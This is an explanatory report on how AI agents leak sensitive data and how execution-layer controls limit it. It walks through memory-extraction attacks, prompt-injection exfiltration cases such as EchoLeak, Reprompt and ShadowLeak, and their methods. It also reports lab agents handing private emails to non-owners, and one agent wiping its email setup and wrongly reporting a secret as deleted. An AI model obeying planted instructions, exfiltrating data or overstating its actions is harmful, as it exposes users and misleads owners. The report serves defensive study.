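# How AI agents disclose sensitive information, and how execution-layer controls limit it

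## What counts as disclosure of sensitive information by an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with software that lets it call tools and act on the results. Companies use agents to answer customers and handle personnel paperwork, and individuals use them to book flights or sort their mail. Most of this work needs access to private data, which an agent can then pass to someone who should not have it. Security specialists call this sensitive information disclosure. The data at risk includes personal details, health and financial records, confidential business data, passwords and legal documents, according to *LLM02:2025 Sensitive Information Disclosure*, a page from OWASP, an open community that ranks software security risks.

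*Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in agents, describes early chatbots as systems that accessed no outside data, kept no state and took no action in the world. A developer could protect privacy at a single point by filtering the final answer. An agent has no such point because it draws on many data stores at once, moves data through intermediate steps the user never sees, keeps notes between conversations, and often holds broader permissions than any one task requires.

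### How an agent works

An invented example illustrates the parts. An online kitchenware shop runs a support agent with one tool that looks up any order in the shop's database, another that sends email, and a memory that all customers share.

Suppose a customer writes that her kettle arrived cracked.

1. The software around the model assembles a text from the shop's standing instructions, descriptions of the tools, any notes from memory that look relevant, and the customer's message. This text is the *context*: everything the model receives before it produces its next output.
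2. The model produces a *tool call*, a structured request such as "look up order 4417". It cannot open the database itself. Other software carries out the request and adds the result to the context.
3. The model receives the longer context and produces its next output, which may be another tool call (an email to the kettle's manufacturer, say) or a reply to the customer.
4. The loop repeats until the task is done, and the software may then save a note to memory.

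A *session* is one bounded run of an agent, for one user or one task. The model retains nothing when a session ends. *Agent memory* is stored text that the software puts back into the context in later sessions. The model outputs only text, and the *execution layer* is everything between that text and its effects, such as a sent email: tool permissions, credentials, the sandbox (a closed environment in which code runs), the network, storage and the display.

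The weak point is the agent's context. Google's *Focus on Agents*, an extension of the risk map in the company's Secure AI Framework (SAIF), describes how an agent combines its instructions, the user's query, memory and outside information into a single prompt. Developers often put special markers between these parts to help the model tell instructions from data, and Google considers that separation critical. But the markers show at most where a passage came from, not who is allowed to know it.

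A rule in the shop's database could tie each order to the customer who placed it. When the agent looks up an order, the customer's name, street and phone number enter its context as plain text, without that rule. Unless something in the execution layer keeps track of the phone number, the model's interpretation of the situation determines whether the number ends up in an email. The shop can write "never reveal phone numbers" into the standing instructions. OWASP suggests restrictions of this sort, but warns that the model may not follow them and that an attacker may bypass them.

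### From source to recipient

An AI agent discloses sensitive information when the data reaches a recipient who should not have it. The data starts in a *source*, passes through a *context*, and leaves through a *channel* to the *recipient*.

Lahjouji and Colaco list six sources of sensitive information: databases, files, document collections that the agent searches, tools and outside services, agent memory, and messages between agents. These sources differ in how much built-in protection they have. A database can enforce an access policy down to the row and column, but a file usually has no policy of its own, so an agent that can open a file can read all of it.

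The agent's answer is the most visible channel and the one that output filters check. Google also lists sharing a document with an attacker, writing an email, opening a web address that contains private data, and displaying an image whose address contains it. The last two work because the browser sends the requested address, including any data in it, to the web server. Lahjouji and Colaco add channels inside the system itself, including the agent's queries, the values it passes to tools and the trace of its reasoning. Logs can disclose information too. Google points out that application logs may store whole interactions, including the data that tools returned, and the shop's technicians can then read things that no customer meant to tell them.

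An agent can read sensitive data without disclosing it, as when it opens a customer's order to answer that customer. *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026), from the Singapore AI Safety Institute, reported that the language model used as an automated judge commonly marked an agent down for accessing sensitive data even when nothing had left the system. A disclosure also need not repeat the data word for word. Lahjouji and Colaco count it as a leak if an outsider can work out from an agent's answers that a particular document is in a private collection. This is reasonable, since the presence of a name in a clinic's files can be as revealing as the file itself.

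The hard part of the definition is deciding who "should not have" the information. A common answer comes from *contextual integrity*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. Under this theory, a flow of information is acceptable if it fits the setting's norms about who sends the information, who receives it, and on what terms. The information's secrecy alone does not decide this. The shop's courier must have the customer's street address, and the customer may ask to check it, but another customer may not have it. The kettle's manufacturer needs the model number and a description of the crack, but it needs the address only if it is sending a replacement. Google gives a similar example of an agent that shares someone's health history when it is supposed to be booking a restaurant table.

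Contextual integrity identifies failures that a permission check would miss. The shop's agent has permission to read orders and send email, so the system can allow every step of a bad disclosure. But people seldom write the norms down, and they disagree about them. The Singapore institute and its Korean counterpart encountered this problem when they tested agents on office and customer-service tasks. They distinguished data that is sensitive in itself (a password), data that is sensitive because of its audience (internal notes sent to an outside party) and data that is sensitive because a company policy makes it so, but acknowledged that the three overlap. Although they gave the agents written guidelines for many of the tasks, people at the two institutes who checked a tenth of the runs by hand disagreed with the automated judge on 18% of the safety scores, compared with 6% or 7% of the scores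 for whether the agent had done the task correctly. Some of that gap arose because the judge confused access with disclosure, and some probably arose because it is harder to decide whether an agent handled data safely than whether it completed a task correctly.

### Three routes

Leaks from agents fall into three broad routes, and the shop can suffer all of them.

In *direct extraction*, someone asks the agent for protected data and receives it in the answer. For example, a stranger gives a shop's chat agent another customer's order number and asks where the parcel is going. The agent looks up the order and replies with the customer's name and street.

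In *indirect leakage*, an agent discloses protected data through a channel other than a requested answer, or as a by-product of another task. For example, an agent emailing a manufacturer about a customer's cracked kettle might paste in her complete order record, including her phone number and everything else she bought that day. In this case, nobody requested the extra data and no attacker was involved. An attacker can also cause indirect leakage, most often through *indirect prompt injection*, in which the attacker plants instructions in content the agent reads and the agent follows them as if its user had given them.

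In *cross-session contamination*, data or instructions from one user or session reach another through shared state. For example, a customer tells an agent that she has left her husband and wants her parcels sent to her sister's flat. The agent saves a note of this to shared memory. Two days later, a man asks how to change a delivery address. The software retrieves the note because it looks relevant, and the agent describes her case to him as an example.

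| Route | Source | Channel | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct extraction | Order database, after a lookup that the stranger requested | The answer in the chat | The stranger who typed the order number |
| Indirect leakage | Order database, after a lookup for the customer's own complaint | Email | The kettle's manufacturer |
| Cross-session contamination | Shared memory, which the software searched unprompted | The answer in the chat | A customer who asked about something else |

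Classifying a leak starts with how the data, or the instruction that triggered the leak, got into the agent's context. If either came from another user or session through shared state, the leak is cross-session contamination. Otherwise, it is direct extraction if the data left in a requested answer, and indirect leakage if it left any other way. "Shared state" here means whatever the agent's software carries over between sessions, such as memory or a leftover file. The order database holds every customer's records, but it is not shared state because the shop keeps it as a business record. Order 4418 leaked because the agent fetched it for the wrong person.

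Some people also use "indirect" for a request that hides its aim. For example, a stranger might ask the shop's agent for a birthday poem that mentions the street where order 4418 is going. Under the sorting rule this is still direct extraction, because the person who asked gets the data in the answer.

The rule gives each leak one label, but real leaks can combine routes. Lahjouji and Colaco describe attacks in which a crafted message makes an agent reveal the contents of its memory, including other users' records. The data enters through shared state and leaves in a requested answer. An attacker could also chat with the shop's agent until it saves a planted instruction to memory. In a later customer's session, the agent could follow that instruction and email her order details to the attacker. Both halves of a combined leak are worth recording, because blocking either one would have stopped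 it.

### Other ways to divide the subject

There is no settled taxonomy of these risks, as the Singapore AI Safety Institute wrote in January 2026. The existing catalogues are also long. A crosswalk in OWASP's *Resources Library* connects OWASP's generative AI risks to established security, governance and compliance frameworks, and covers 51 vulnerabilities from four source lists.

Google distinguishes between disclosure of data that people and connected systems supply while the agent is in use and disclosure of data from the model's training. Models can memorise parts of their training text and repeat them to anyone. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats this risk separately from leaks in the systems built around a model. The risk arises in training, regardless of what access an agent later receives, and is outside the scope of this report.

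Google's map also spreads leaks that occur while an agent is in use across several headings. Most belong under "Sensitive Data Disclosure". But Google classes an agent that shares private data by emailing the wrong "Mike" as an accidental "Rogue Action", and it covers the failure to isolate memory between users in its description of the memory component. The shop's email to the manufacturer could fit under either of the first two headings. Spreading leaks out this way is tolerable in a map meant to help developers secure each component, but it would make leaks hard to count.

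OWASP groups disclosures by the harm they cause. Its 2025 entry LLM02, the second of ten risks for applications built on large language models, covers both a user who receives another user's personal data (cross-session contamination) and an attacker who gets past input filters (direct extraction). *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) maps this entry and OWASP's separate entry on leaked system prompts (the developer's standing instructions) to the same long-established class of software weakness, the exposure of sensitive information.

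OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its top 10 risks for LLM applications on 3 August 2026. Sensitive information disclosure remains second, behind prompt injection, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by the security vendor Invicti, reports that the entry on system prompts has become "Hidden Context Exposure" and now covers tool descriptions, retrieved policy text and anything else in the context that the user does not see. It also reports that prompt injection covers planted instructions that persist in memory, and that "Improper Output Handling" covers displays that automatically load external images or pages. An attack that plants an instruction in memory and later sends out a customer's address through an image would therefore fall under three of the ten entries. OWASP also keeps a separate list for agents,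 first published in December 2025.

Lahjouji and Colaco separate what leaks from what triggers the leak. They name six outcomes:

- sensitive data in the final answer;
- exposure at an intermediate step;
- exposure of a database's structure;
- facts that an outsider can infer;
- facts that emerge only when someone combines several releases;
- flows that break a policy or a person's consent.

The scheme also classifies disclosures by four triggers: prompt injection, poisoned memory, excessive permissions and a compromised partner agent. The leak of order 4418 would count as sensitive data in the final answer, triggered by excessive permissions. The scheme fits memory less well, because it classifies the extraction of other users' stored records as inference, although an agent may reproduce such a record word for word.

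Classifying disclosures by outcome catches something that classifying them by route can miss. Suppose a shop's agent confirms in one chat that an email address belongs to a customer, and in another chat tells the same caller which town that customer's parcel is going to. The shop's policy might permit each answer, and a reviewer classifying disclosures by route would then find none in either chat. But a stalker could combine the answers to learn which town to search for the customer. Lahjouji and Colaco call this compositional leakage and judge that controls on single steps address it less than any other outcome.

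## How do people obtain protected data by asking an agent for it?

To learn a customer's street, the stranger in the kitchenware shop's chat only had to type an order number and ask where the parcel was going. The agent did the rest:

1. The shop had given the agent its own account on the order database. Since the agent serves every customer, the account can read every order.
2. The model received the stranger's question and produced a tool call to look up order 4418. The call contained the order number but nothing about who was asking.
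3. The database checked whether the agent's account could read order 4418. It could, so the database returned the whole record.
4. The record entered the context, and the model produced a reply that included the street.

The database made the only access check in this sequence, and it checked the agent's rights, not the stranger's. After that, the model alone decided whether the stranger should have the street, and it had to base that decision on a chat the stranger was writing.

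### The confused deputy

A *confused deputy* is a program that uses authority granted by one party to serve another. The problem is older than AI agents. For example, an office print server might have permission to open every file on the network. A clerk who isn't allowed to open a colleague's salary letter could then get a copy by asking the server to print it, because the file system checks only whether the server's account has access.

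Programmers can fix the print server by making it pass on the clerk's identity with each job, and the same fix works for some agents. But an agent accepts any request a person can put into words, rather than the one kind a print server accepts, and then chooses its own tools. An agent that people reach by chat or email may also have only a display name to identify the person asking.

In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break a group of agents in a live laboratory environment. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a model to messaging channels, memory and tools. Each agent had an owner, an email account and a virtual machine on which it could run commands. People other than the owner could also message the agents, and the agents did most of what these people asked, even without a stated reason,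 as long as the request did not look harmful. They ran commands, listed and transferred files, and disclosed private emails, sometimes for people whom the owner had never mentioned.

Shapira and colleagues showed that these failures occur but did not try to estimate how often. They also gave the agents unrestricted use of tools and, in some cases, administrator rights, which a careful company would not do.

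### Instructions, records and credentials

One target is the agent's standing instructions, which the model can repeat or paraphrase like any other text in its context. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on "prompt leaking", which extracted hidden instructions from applications whose inner workings the attackers could not see. Such instructions seldom contain personal data, but they can reveal which tools the agent has and what its developer told it to withhold, which helps an attacker plan a request for more valuable information.

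The OpenClaw agents protected their instructions better than most agents do. The instructions were stored in configuration files, along with a profile of the owner, and the software inserted these files into the context at every turn. When someone other than the owner asked for the files, the agents refused. They treated few other requests as overtly suspicious, and they would list and hand over other files for the same people.

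Records that an agent reaches through tools are a less predictable target. Attackers have already reconstructed private records from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems, which search a document collection and add the matching passages to the context. In a simple RAG system, the asker's words go straight to the search. With an agent, as *Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents* (2026) points out, the model first chooses a tool and then writes the arguments for it. If someone asks for the shop's supplier contracts, the agent might search the product catalogue instead, or reword the question and retrieve the wrong contract. These extra steps make the attack less reliable, but they aren't access control, because the tool still returns records under the agent's account rather than the asker's.

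Credentials are the passwords, keys and access tokens that let an agent log in to other services. If the agent can open the file that holds them, or if a developer has pasted them into its instructions, someone can ask the agent for them. Shapira and colleagues note that an OpenClaw agent installed on a personal computer can by default access all the files and credentials on that machine, and they ran their agents on separate virtual machines instead. A leaked credential is usually worse than a leaked record, because the person who obtains it can keep using it without the agent.

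In one test, a researcher emailed a fictional password to Ash, an agent that belonged to someone else, and asked it to keep the password secret. Ash did not reveal the password but revealed that there was a secret. The researcher then pressed Ash to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it eventually wiped its local email setup and reported that the secret was gone. Ash's owner could still see the email on the email provider's website.

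### Stored memory

Agent memory often consists of past exchanges. For each new question, the software retrieves the most similar ones, often as worked examples. If all users share one memory, it may retrieve other people's questions, such as a doctor's question to a medical-records agent, which may name a patient. Extracting such an entry combines cross-session contamination with direct extraction.

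Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Isolated but Exposed*, describe the usual request as having two parts, an "anchor" that steers the search towards a topic and a command that tells the model to reproduce whatever the search found. A request for everything in the context often fails. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the length and structure of an agent's context, in which the model attends to the broader task instructions and passes over the retrieved records. An effective request therefore identifies the retrieved records specifically and asks for them in a form that the agent normally produces. If the agent answers by writing and running code, the request asks for the records in the code's output.

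The best-known attack of this type is MEXTRA, which Wang and colleagues published in 2025. According to Huang and colleagues, it was the first to show systematically that an outsider could extract other users' private questions from an agent's memory. The attacker sends ordinary messages and sees only what any user would. In the basic version, the attacker knows roughly what the agent is for. In the advanced version, the attacker has also worked out something about how the memory search works, such as whether it matches wording or meaning.

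Huang and colleagues adapted two agents from this work, one that answers questions about health records and one that carries out tasks on the web, and gave each a memory of 200 entries. Thirty requests extracted 55 different entries from the health-records agent and 57 from the web agent. The agents disclosed everything their searches retrieved, so only the searches limited how many entries could be extracted. The health-records agent retrieved four entries per request, or 120 in all, but more than half were repeats.

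An attacker who wants the rest of the memory therefore has to ask about topics that earlier requests missed. Some attackers pick topics at random from an outside collection of text. Others choose them based on what they have already extracted. *ADAM* describes an attack of the second kind, which estimates how the contents of the memory are distributed, then chooses its next query using entropy, a measure of uncertainty, to extract as much as possible. In the shop, an attacker whose first answers all concerned broken kettles might ask about gift orders next.

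*ADAM* reports a 100% success rate in its best case. Wizwand's online leaderboard, *Data Extraction Attack on Agent Memory on EhrAgent (test)*, lists scores of 80 for ADAM and 55 for MEXTRA against a health-records agent running ChatGPT-4. The leaderboard doesn't explain its scale, so the attacks' ranking is more informative than the size of the gap.

All of these attacks depend on a memory that users share. Gao and colleagues write that OpenAI, Anthropic and Mem0, which supplies memory software for agents, tie each user's memory to an identifier that no other user can reach, so an attacker's queries retrieve only the attacker's own entries. They conclude that no request lets one user extract another's memory under this arrangement, though their own attack still reaches isolated memory through a malicious tool. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues,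 2026) lists retrieval restricted to the requesting party among five requirements for governing agent memory. The extraction rates above therefore show the risk for agents built with a shared memory, such as the kitchenware shop's, and not for users of the large commercial assistants.

### Memory, documents and tools on one scale

Researchers have mostly studied each kind of target separately and counted leaks differently, so their results are hard to compare. Huang and colleagues applied one procedure to memory, a document collection and tools. They sent each agent 30 requests designed to extract data, and repeated the requests with five random seeds on each of five models.

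For each request, *U* is the set of private items that the software selected for the agent's use, and *V* is the set that the attacker could recover from the visible output. A request leaked something if *V* contained at least one item, and leaked completely if *V* contained every item in *U* (*U* ⊆ *V*).

The tool tests took two forms. In one, the private data appeared in the arguments of a tool call that the attacker could see, which is strictly indirect leakage. In the other, the agent repeated the tool's result to the attacker. The table gives the share of requests that leaked at least some of the data, followed by the share that leaked all of it.

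| Model | Memory (both agents) | Documents | Tool arguments | Repeated tool results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 100% / 100% | 95% / 21% | 28% / 26% | 37% / 36% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 100% / 100% | 98% / 20% | 27% / 27% | 37% / 37% |
| qwen3.5-plus | 100% / 100% | 80% / 0% | 31% / 31% | 40% / 40% |
| DeepSeek | 100% / 100% | 80% / 0% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 99% |
| GPT-4o | 100% / 100% | 80% / 0% | 99% / 49% | 100% / 100% |

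Memory leaked completely every time. Documents leaked often but rarely in full, and retrieving more documents did not help the attacker get complete sets. When the software retrieved four documents per request instead of two, MiniMax-M2.5 leaked something every time, but its rate of complete leaks fell from 21% to 6%. For tools, the results depended heavily on the model.

The memories held 200 entries and the document collection only five, and the agents did different work, so the table doesn't prove that memory is inherently more prone to leaks than a document collection. Three models also leaked documents in exactly 80% of requests in every run, which suggests that the set of requests determined that figure more than the models did. Huang and colleagues present their document and tool agents as controlled test cases and do not claim to have reproduced the complexity of deployed systems.

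Leak rates depended heavily on how the requests were worded. The main tests used explicit phrasing, such as a demand for an exact copy. When the researchers removed this phrasing from the tool requests and kept the task the same, leak rates fell to between 0% and 7%, so the high rates came from deliberate attempts at extraction. On some targets, simple requests did at least as well as the study's specially constructed ones.

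The researchers also checked 200 of the outputs by hand and found sensitive information in 100 of them. Twelve of those 100 contained no exact match with a private item, because the agent had paraphrased or compressed the information. A filter that searches replies for exact copies of protected data would have missed all twelve.

### Refusing the number and forwarding the email

An agent can recognise that data is sensitive, refuse to state it, and then disclose it anyway. Shapira and colleagues tested this with an agent called Jarvis, which managed the mailbox of a fictional graphic designer named Danny. They planted his Social Security number, bank account number and medical details in ordinary correspondence, including an email about a shoe refund. During the setup, the agent declined to send some of this information by email, so the researchers sent it manually.

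A researcher posing as a colleague of Danny's then contacted Jarvis. Jarvis refused a direct request for the Social Security number in the email, but it supplied a list of recent emails when the researcher asked for one and cited an urgent deadline. He asked for the text of each email with a summary, and Jarvis returned the shoe email with the Social Security and bank account numbers intact. When he asked Jarvis to check whether it had missed anything, the list grew from six emails to eighteen, and one of the added emails contained another person's secret.

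A model can refuse a request for a Social Security number before it opens anything, because the request names the sensitive data. A request for recent emails sounds like routine office work, and the number appears only in what the tool returns. To catch it, the model would have to check its own reply for anything this particular person should not have, while also trying to complete the task. An instruction never to reveal Social Security numbers may help with the first request but do little for the second.

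Ash, the agent that had kept the password secret, disclosed emails during a longer conversation. A researcher who did not own Ash asked for help with some lost emails and rejected every solution Ash proposed. He accused Ash of breaching privacy, and Ash apologised. He then said that time was running out and asked for a file listing all emails since the previous day, arguing that filtering a list would be faster. Ash sent him 124 records with senders and subject lines, most of them unrelated to him. When he asked for the text as well, Ash sent the contents of nine unrelated emails.

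An agent can disclose private information even when it refuses a request. When a researcher asked another agent, Doug, to arrange a meeting with its owner, Doug treated the request as suspicious and declined, but it disclosed the owner's private email address during the exchange.

### Would better-trained refusal solve the problem?

There is some evidence that a better model would leak less, and the choice of model can make a large difference. In tests by Huang and colleagues, the same requests made one model put private data into tool arguments 27% of the time and another 100% of the time. Most of those leaks also depended on explicit demands for copies, which it seems a model could learn to recognise. Ash and Jarvis ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and a different model might have refused to hand over the emails. Newer models than these are now available, and they may well refuse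 more.

A stronger model did not remove the problem in the laboratory, however. Doug and a second agent, Mira, ran on Claude Opus 4.6, which Shapira and colleagues chose for its strong performance on agentic tasks. Both still ran commands and handed over files at the request of people who had no authority over the agents. Because the evidence comes from two agents with very loose permissions, it can't establish a failure rate for the model.

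Attackers can also improve their chances by trying repeatedly. If a model refuses 95% of extraction attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 30 succeeds is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that refuses one request will probably refuse a similar one. This lowers the chance of success, but an attacker who learns from each refusal can raise it again.

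The most serious difficulty is that the model often lacks the information it needs to decide correctly whether to answer. The customer who placed order 4418 and a stranger who found the number on a discarded parcel can type exactly the same message. Answering will sometimes disclose the customer's street to the stranger, but refusing fails the customer. Training cannot teach the model to tell identical messages apart, so the shop has to establish who is asking before the lookup. If the lookup tool returned only the logged-in customer's orders, the stranger's question would not bring the address into the model's context, so the model could not disclose it.

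## How do instructions hidden in documents and web pages make an agent send data out?

The shop can stop the stranger by limiting lookups to the logged-in customer. That check doesn't help when an authorised person makes the request but an attacker has written part of the text the agent reads.

Suppose the shop's manager asks the agent to summarise the day's complaints. An attacker sent one of them and added a line below the complaint in white text on a white background. In that line, the attacker asks whoever handles the message to send the week's orders to an outside email address.

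1. The software adds the complaints to the context. The hidden line looks like any other line there, because the model receives the characters without their colour.
2. The model treats the line as part of its task and produces a tool call to look up the week's orders. The database allows the lookup, because the manager may read every order.
3. The model produces another tool call, which emails the orders to the attacker.
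4. The manager receives her summary, which doesn't mention the email.

This attack is called indirect prompt injection. The agent is again a confused deputy, but the attacker only has to put text where the agent will read it, without interacting with the agent directly.

### Why the model follows planted text

Models are useful because they follow written instructions, but they may follow instructions from anyone whose text reaches them. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains that models cannot reliably judge an instruction by its source. Developers train models to prioritize their standing instructions over other text, but *Whispers in the Machine* (Evertz, Chlosta and colleagues, 2024) points out that no hard boundary enforces this priority, so a carefully worded passage can override it.

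Willison named "prompt injection" after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the typed text to the database separately. A language model receives its instructions and the text it has to process through the same input. Reddy and Gujral (2025) add in *EchoLeak* that natural language has no fixed format for software to check it against.

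The user is the victim of indirect injection, unlike in jailbreaking, where the user tries to make a model break its own rules. People often confuse injection with jailbreaking. Willison warns that developers who confuse them tend to ignore injection, because they don't much mind if someone tricks a model into saying something embarrassing.

Attackers often hide the planted text from people. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026), they shrink it to a single pixel, make it almost transparent, or put it in page comments and metadata that browsers don't display. But if nobody reads a document before the agent does, a visible instruction can work just as well.

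### How the data gets out

The attacker also needs the data to reach a place they can see. A simple way to do this is to use a web address on the attacker's server, with the data added to it. If the address is for an image, the user's browser may request it as soon as the answer appears, without a click.

An attacker can also extract data through any tool that writes to a place the attacker can read. Researchers at Miggo Security put an instruction in the description of a calendar invitation. When the user asked Google's Gemini assistant an ordinary question about the day's meetings, Gemini wrote a summary of the user's private meetings into a new calendar event and gave a harmless reply. In many company calendars, the attacker could see the new event, according to The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026). Google has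 since fixed the flaw.

Some data leaks leave little trace on the victim's side. In the ShadowLeak attack, hidden text in an email made ChatGPT's Deep Research agent collect sensitive data from a Gmail inbox and visit a web address that contained the data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the request came from the provider's servers, so it might not appear in the user's browser or the company's monitoring. The researchers who found ShadowLeak reported that it succeeded in every controlled test.

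### The lethal trifecta

Willison argues that an agent is open to this kind of theft if it can access private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can communicate externally. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta".

Removing any one of these capabilities blocks the theft. An agent without private data has nothing worth stealing. An agent that reads no untrusted content can still leak data by mistake, but an outsider has no way to steer it. If the shop's agent can't send data out, a planted instruction can still make it look up the week's orders, but the attacker never receives them. Blocking the theft doesn't prevent every other harm, since a planted instruction can also make an agent delete files.

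In practice it is hard to remove one of these conditions, because a single tool often supplies several. An email account holds private messages, accepts text from anyone and can send messages. Willison's example is a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It could read public reports that anyone can file, open private code and publish changes that outsiders can see. Ways to send data out are especially hard to count, because any tool that can make a web request can pass data to an attacker.

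Companies have usually fixed these flaws in their own products by blocking the route through which data could leave, but the model remains just as likely to follow planted instructions. No company does this for users who connect tools from several suppliers, so Willison advises them to avoid combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to send data out.

### EchoLeak

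Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails, files and chats. Outsiders without access to Copilot can still email the employees who use it. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security reported to Microsoft that a single email could make Copilot send out company data. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how the email could do this.

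The email's instructions were worded as if for the human recipient and never mentioned AI, so Microsoft's injection classifier missed the email. The email also covered many common office topics, so that Copilot's search would probably retrieve it when an employee asked about a topic such as leave. The model then followed the instructions and wrote the most sensitive information in its context into the address of an image.

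Two more safeguards should have stopped the image from loading. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, but the filter missed one way of writing them. The employee's browser accepted images only from approved sites, but one of these was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address passed to it, including the attacker's. The data left through that service without the employee clicking anything. The attacker had also written in the email that nobody should refer to it, so Copilot did not name it as a source. Reddy and Gujral write that the employee would have noticed at most what looked like a broken image.

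Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and Aim Security published it on 11 June. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. Microsoft said it had found no sign that anyone had used the flaw against customers.

It is less clear whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia writes that, to the researchers' knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. But Aim Security's Q&A page, *EchoLeak*, says organisations can configure Copilot to ignore external emails. Microsoft may have added that option afterwards, since Reddy and Gujral mention reports that its patches introduced a similar one.

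### Reprompt

Web links to Copilot Personal, Microsoft's assistant for private users, could include a question. Clicking such a link opened Copilot and submitted the question as if the user had typed it. *Reprompt*, a report by the data-security company Varonis, describes how an attacker could replace the question with instructions. The link led to a genuine Microsoft address, so a user who checked it would have found nothing wrong. The instructions also arrived as user input, so marking emails and web pages as untrusted would not have caught them.

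The instructions made Copilot request a page from the attacker's server, with some of the user's data in the address. A safeguard removed sensitive data from the first request but not from later ones, so the instructions told Copilot to do everything twice. The server then replied with a new instruction, such as to send the user's location or a summary of the last conversation. The attacker could use each answer to choose the next instruction, and inspecting the original link would not have revealed what data the attacker wanted. The exchange continued even if the user closed the Copilot tab.

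The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) reported Reprompt in January 2026, after Microsoft had patched it. The attack did not affect business customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot. But in June, Varonis reported a similar chain, SearchLeak, in Copilot Enterprise Search, which can access any company data the employee can. Varonis demonstrated Reprompt in its own tests and did not report any victims.

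### The ServiceNow agents

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to handle internal requests, such as a ticket reporting a broken laptop. Its Now Assist agents can recruit one another for tasks that one agent cannot do alone. The security company AppOmni tested what happens when an attacker writes a ticket for an agent to read.

Aaron Costello, a researcher at AppOmni, created a user who could file tickets but could not read other people's. As that user, he filed a ticket and used its description to tell any agent reading it to copy the contents of a restricted ticket into this one, or to find another agent if it could not do so itself. An administrator then asked an agent that categorises tickets to process it. That agent recruited another that could read and edit records, and the restricted text appeared in Costello's ticket.

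The agents had the administrator's rights because, by default, they run with the rights of whoever starts the task. ServiceNow's injection protection was switched on. In other tests, the agents emailed records out and gave a malicious user an administrator role.

In the main test, the data moved from a ticket the attacker could not read to one he could, without leaving the company's system. An "external" channel in Willison's sense can therefore be internal to the company if the attacker is an employee or contractor with a low-level account.

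ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation. Costello, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), agreed that this "isn't a bug in the AI" but a result of default settings, and he found it alarming for that reason. Customers can change the settings, for example to require a person to approve sensitive actions or to put powerful agents in a separate team, but a company that keeps the defaults stays exposed. AppOmni reported no victims. It sells a product that monitors ServiceNow agents, so it has some interest in making the risk sound serious.

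### Demonstrations and real theft

Researchers demonstrated EchoLeak, Reprompt and the ServiceNow attack, and none has a publicly confirmed victim. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit because it worked on a product in commercial use. The lack of known victims is only moderately reassuring, because a successful theft could easily go unnoticed. An attack like EchoLeak leaves the user with a normal-looking answer, and one like ShadowLeak sends its request from servers the victim doesn't run.

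There is better evidence that people are attempting these attacks. In April 2026, Help Net Security described two searches of the public web for planted instructions, one by Google and one by the security company Forcepoint. Google searched an archive that gathers 2–3 billion pages a month. Many of the instructions it found were jokes, such as a request to "tweet like a bird", or attempts to manipulate search results. Others were meant to steal data, including the keys that programs use to log in to online services. The number of malicious instructions rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

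Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, although Forcepoint saw the same templates on several sites and suspected that someone was producing them with organised tools. By August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for injection against agents. A planted instruction on a web page shows that someone intended an attack, but not that any agent obeyed. Google's search also focused on static public websites, so it could not count instructions sent by email or in support tickets.

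### Measuring leaks with a secret string

To find out how often planted instructions work, researchers need to define a leak in a way that a program can check. Evertz and colleagues placed a secret string *s* among the data an agent could reach and instructed the agent to keep it confidential. They then recorded a transcript

τₙ = (xˢʸˢ, xᵘˢʳ, a₁, …, aₙ),

where xˢʸˢ is the standing instructions, xᵘˢʳ is the user's request, and each *a* is a tool call or a piece of text that the agent produced. The agent has leaked if *s* appears inside any of these outputs that the attacker can observe.

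Testing with a fixed string avoids the disputes over what counts as sensitive that the Singapore and Korean institutes ran into, but it misses leaks in which the agent paraphrases or summarises the secret. Evertz and colleagues consider their test conservative, because an agent that can't protect a fixed string is unlikely to protect anything subtler.

In an initial demonstration, an agent had access to an inbox and to cloud storage, where one document contained a password. A user asked the agent to summarise an email, which contained an instruction to find the document and send the password to the attacker. The attack was run 100 times on each of two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It succeeded in 99% of the 200 attempts. In the two failures, the models used the tools incorrectly rather than refusing.

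The main tests covered ten agents built from six models. Each agent had email, notes, a calendar and cloud storage, containing 64 everyday entries and the secret. The 20 scenarios varied which tool contained the attacker's text and which contained the secret, and the researchers made 100 attempts in each. They used 14 attack strategies, including role-play, translation and disguised spelling. For comparison, they put the secret in every tool and asked for it directly.

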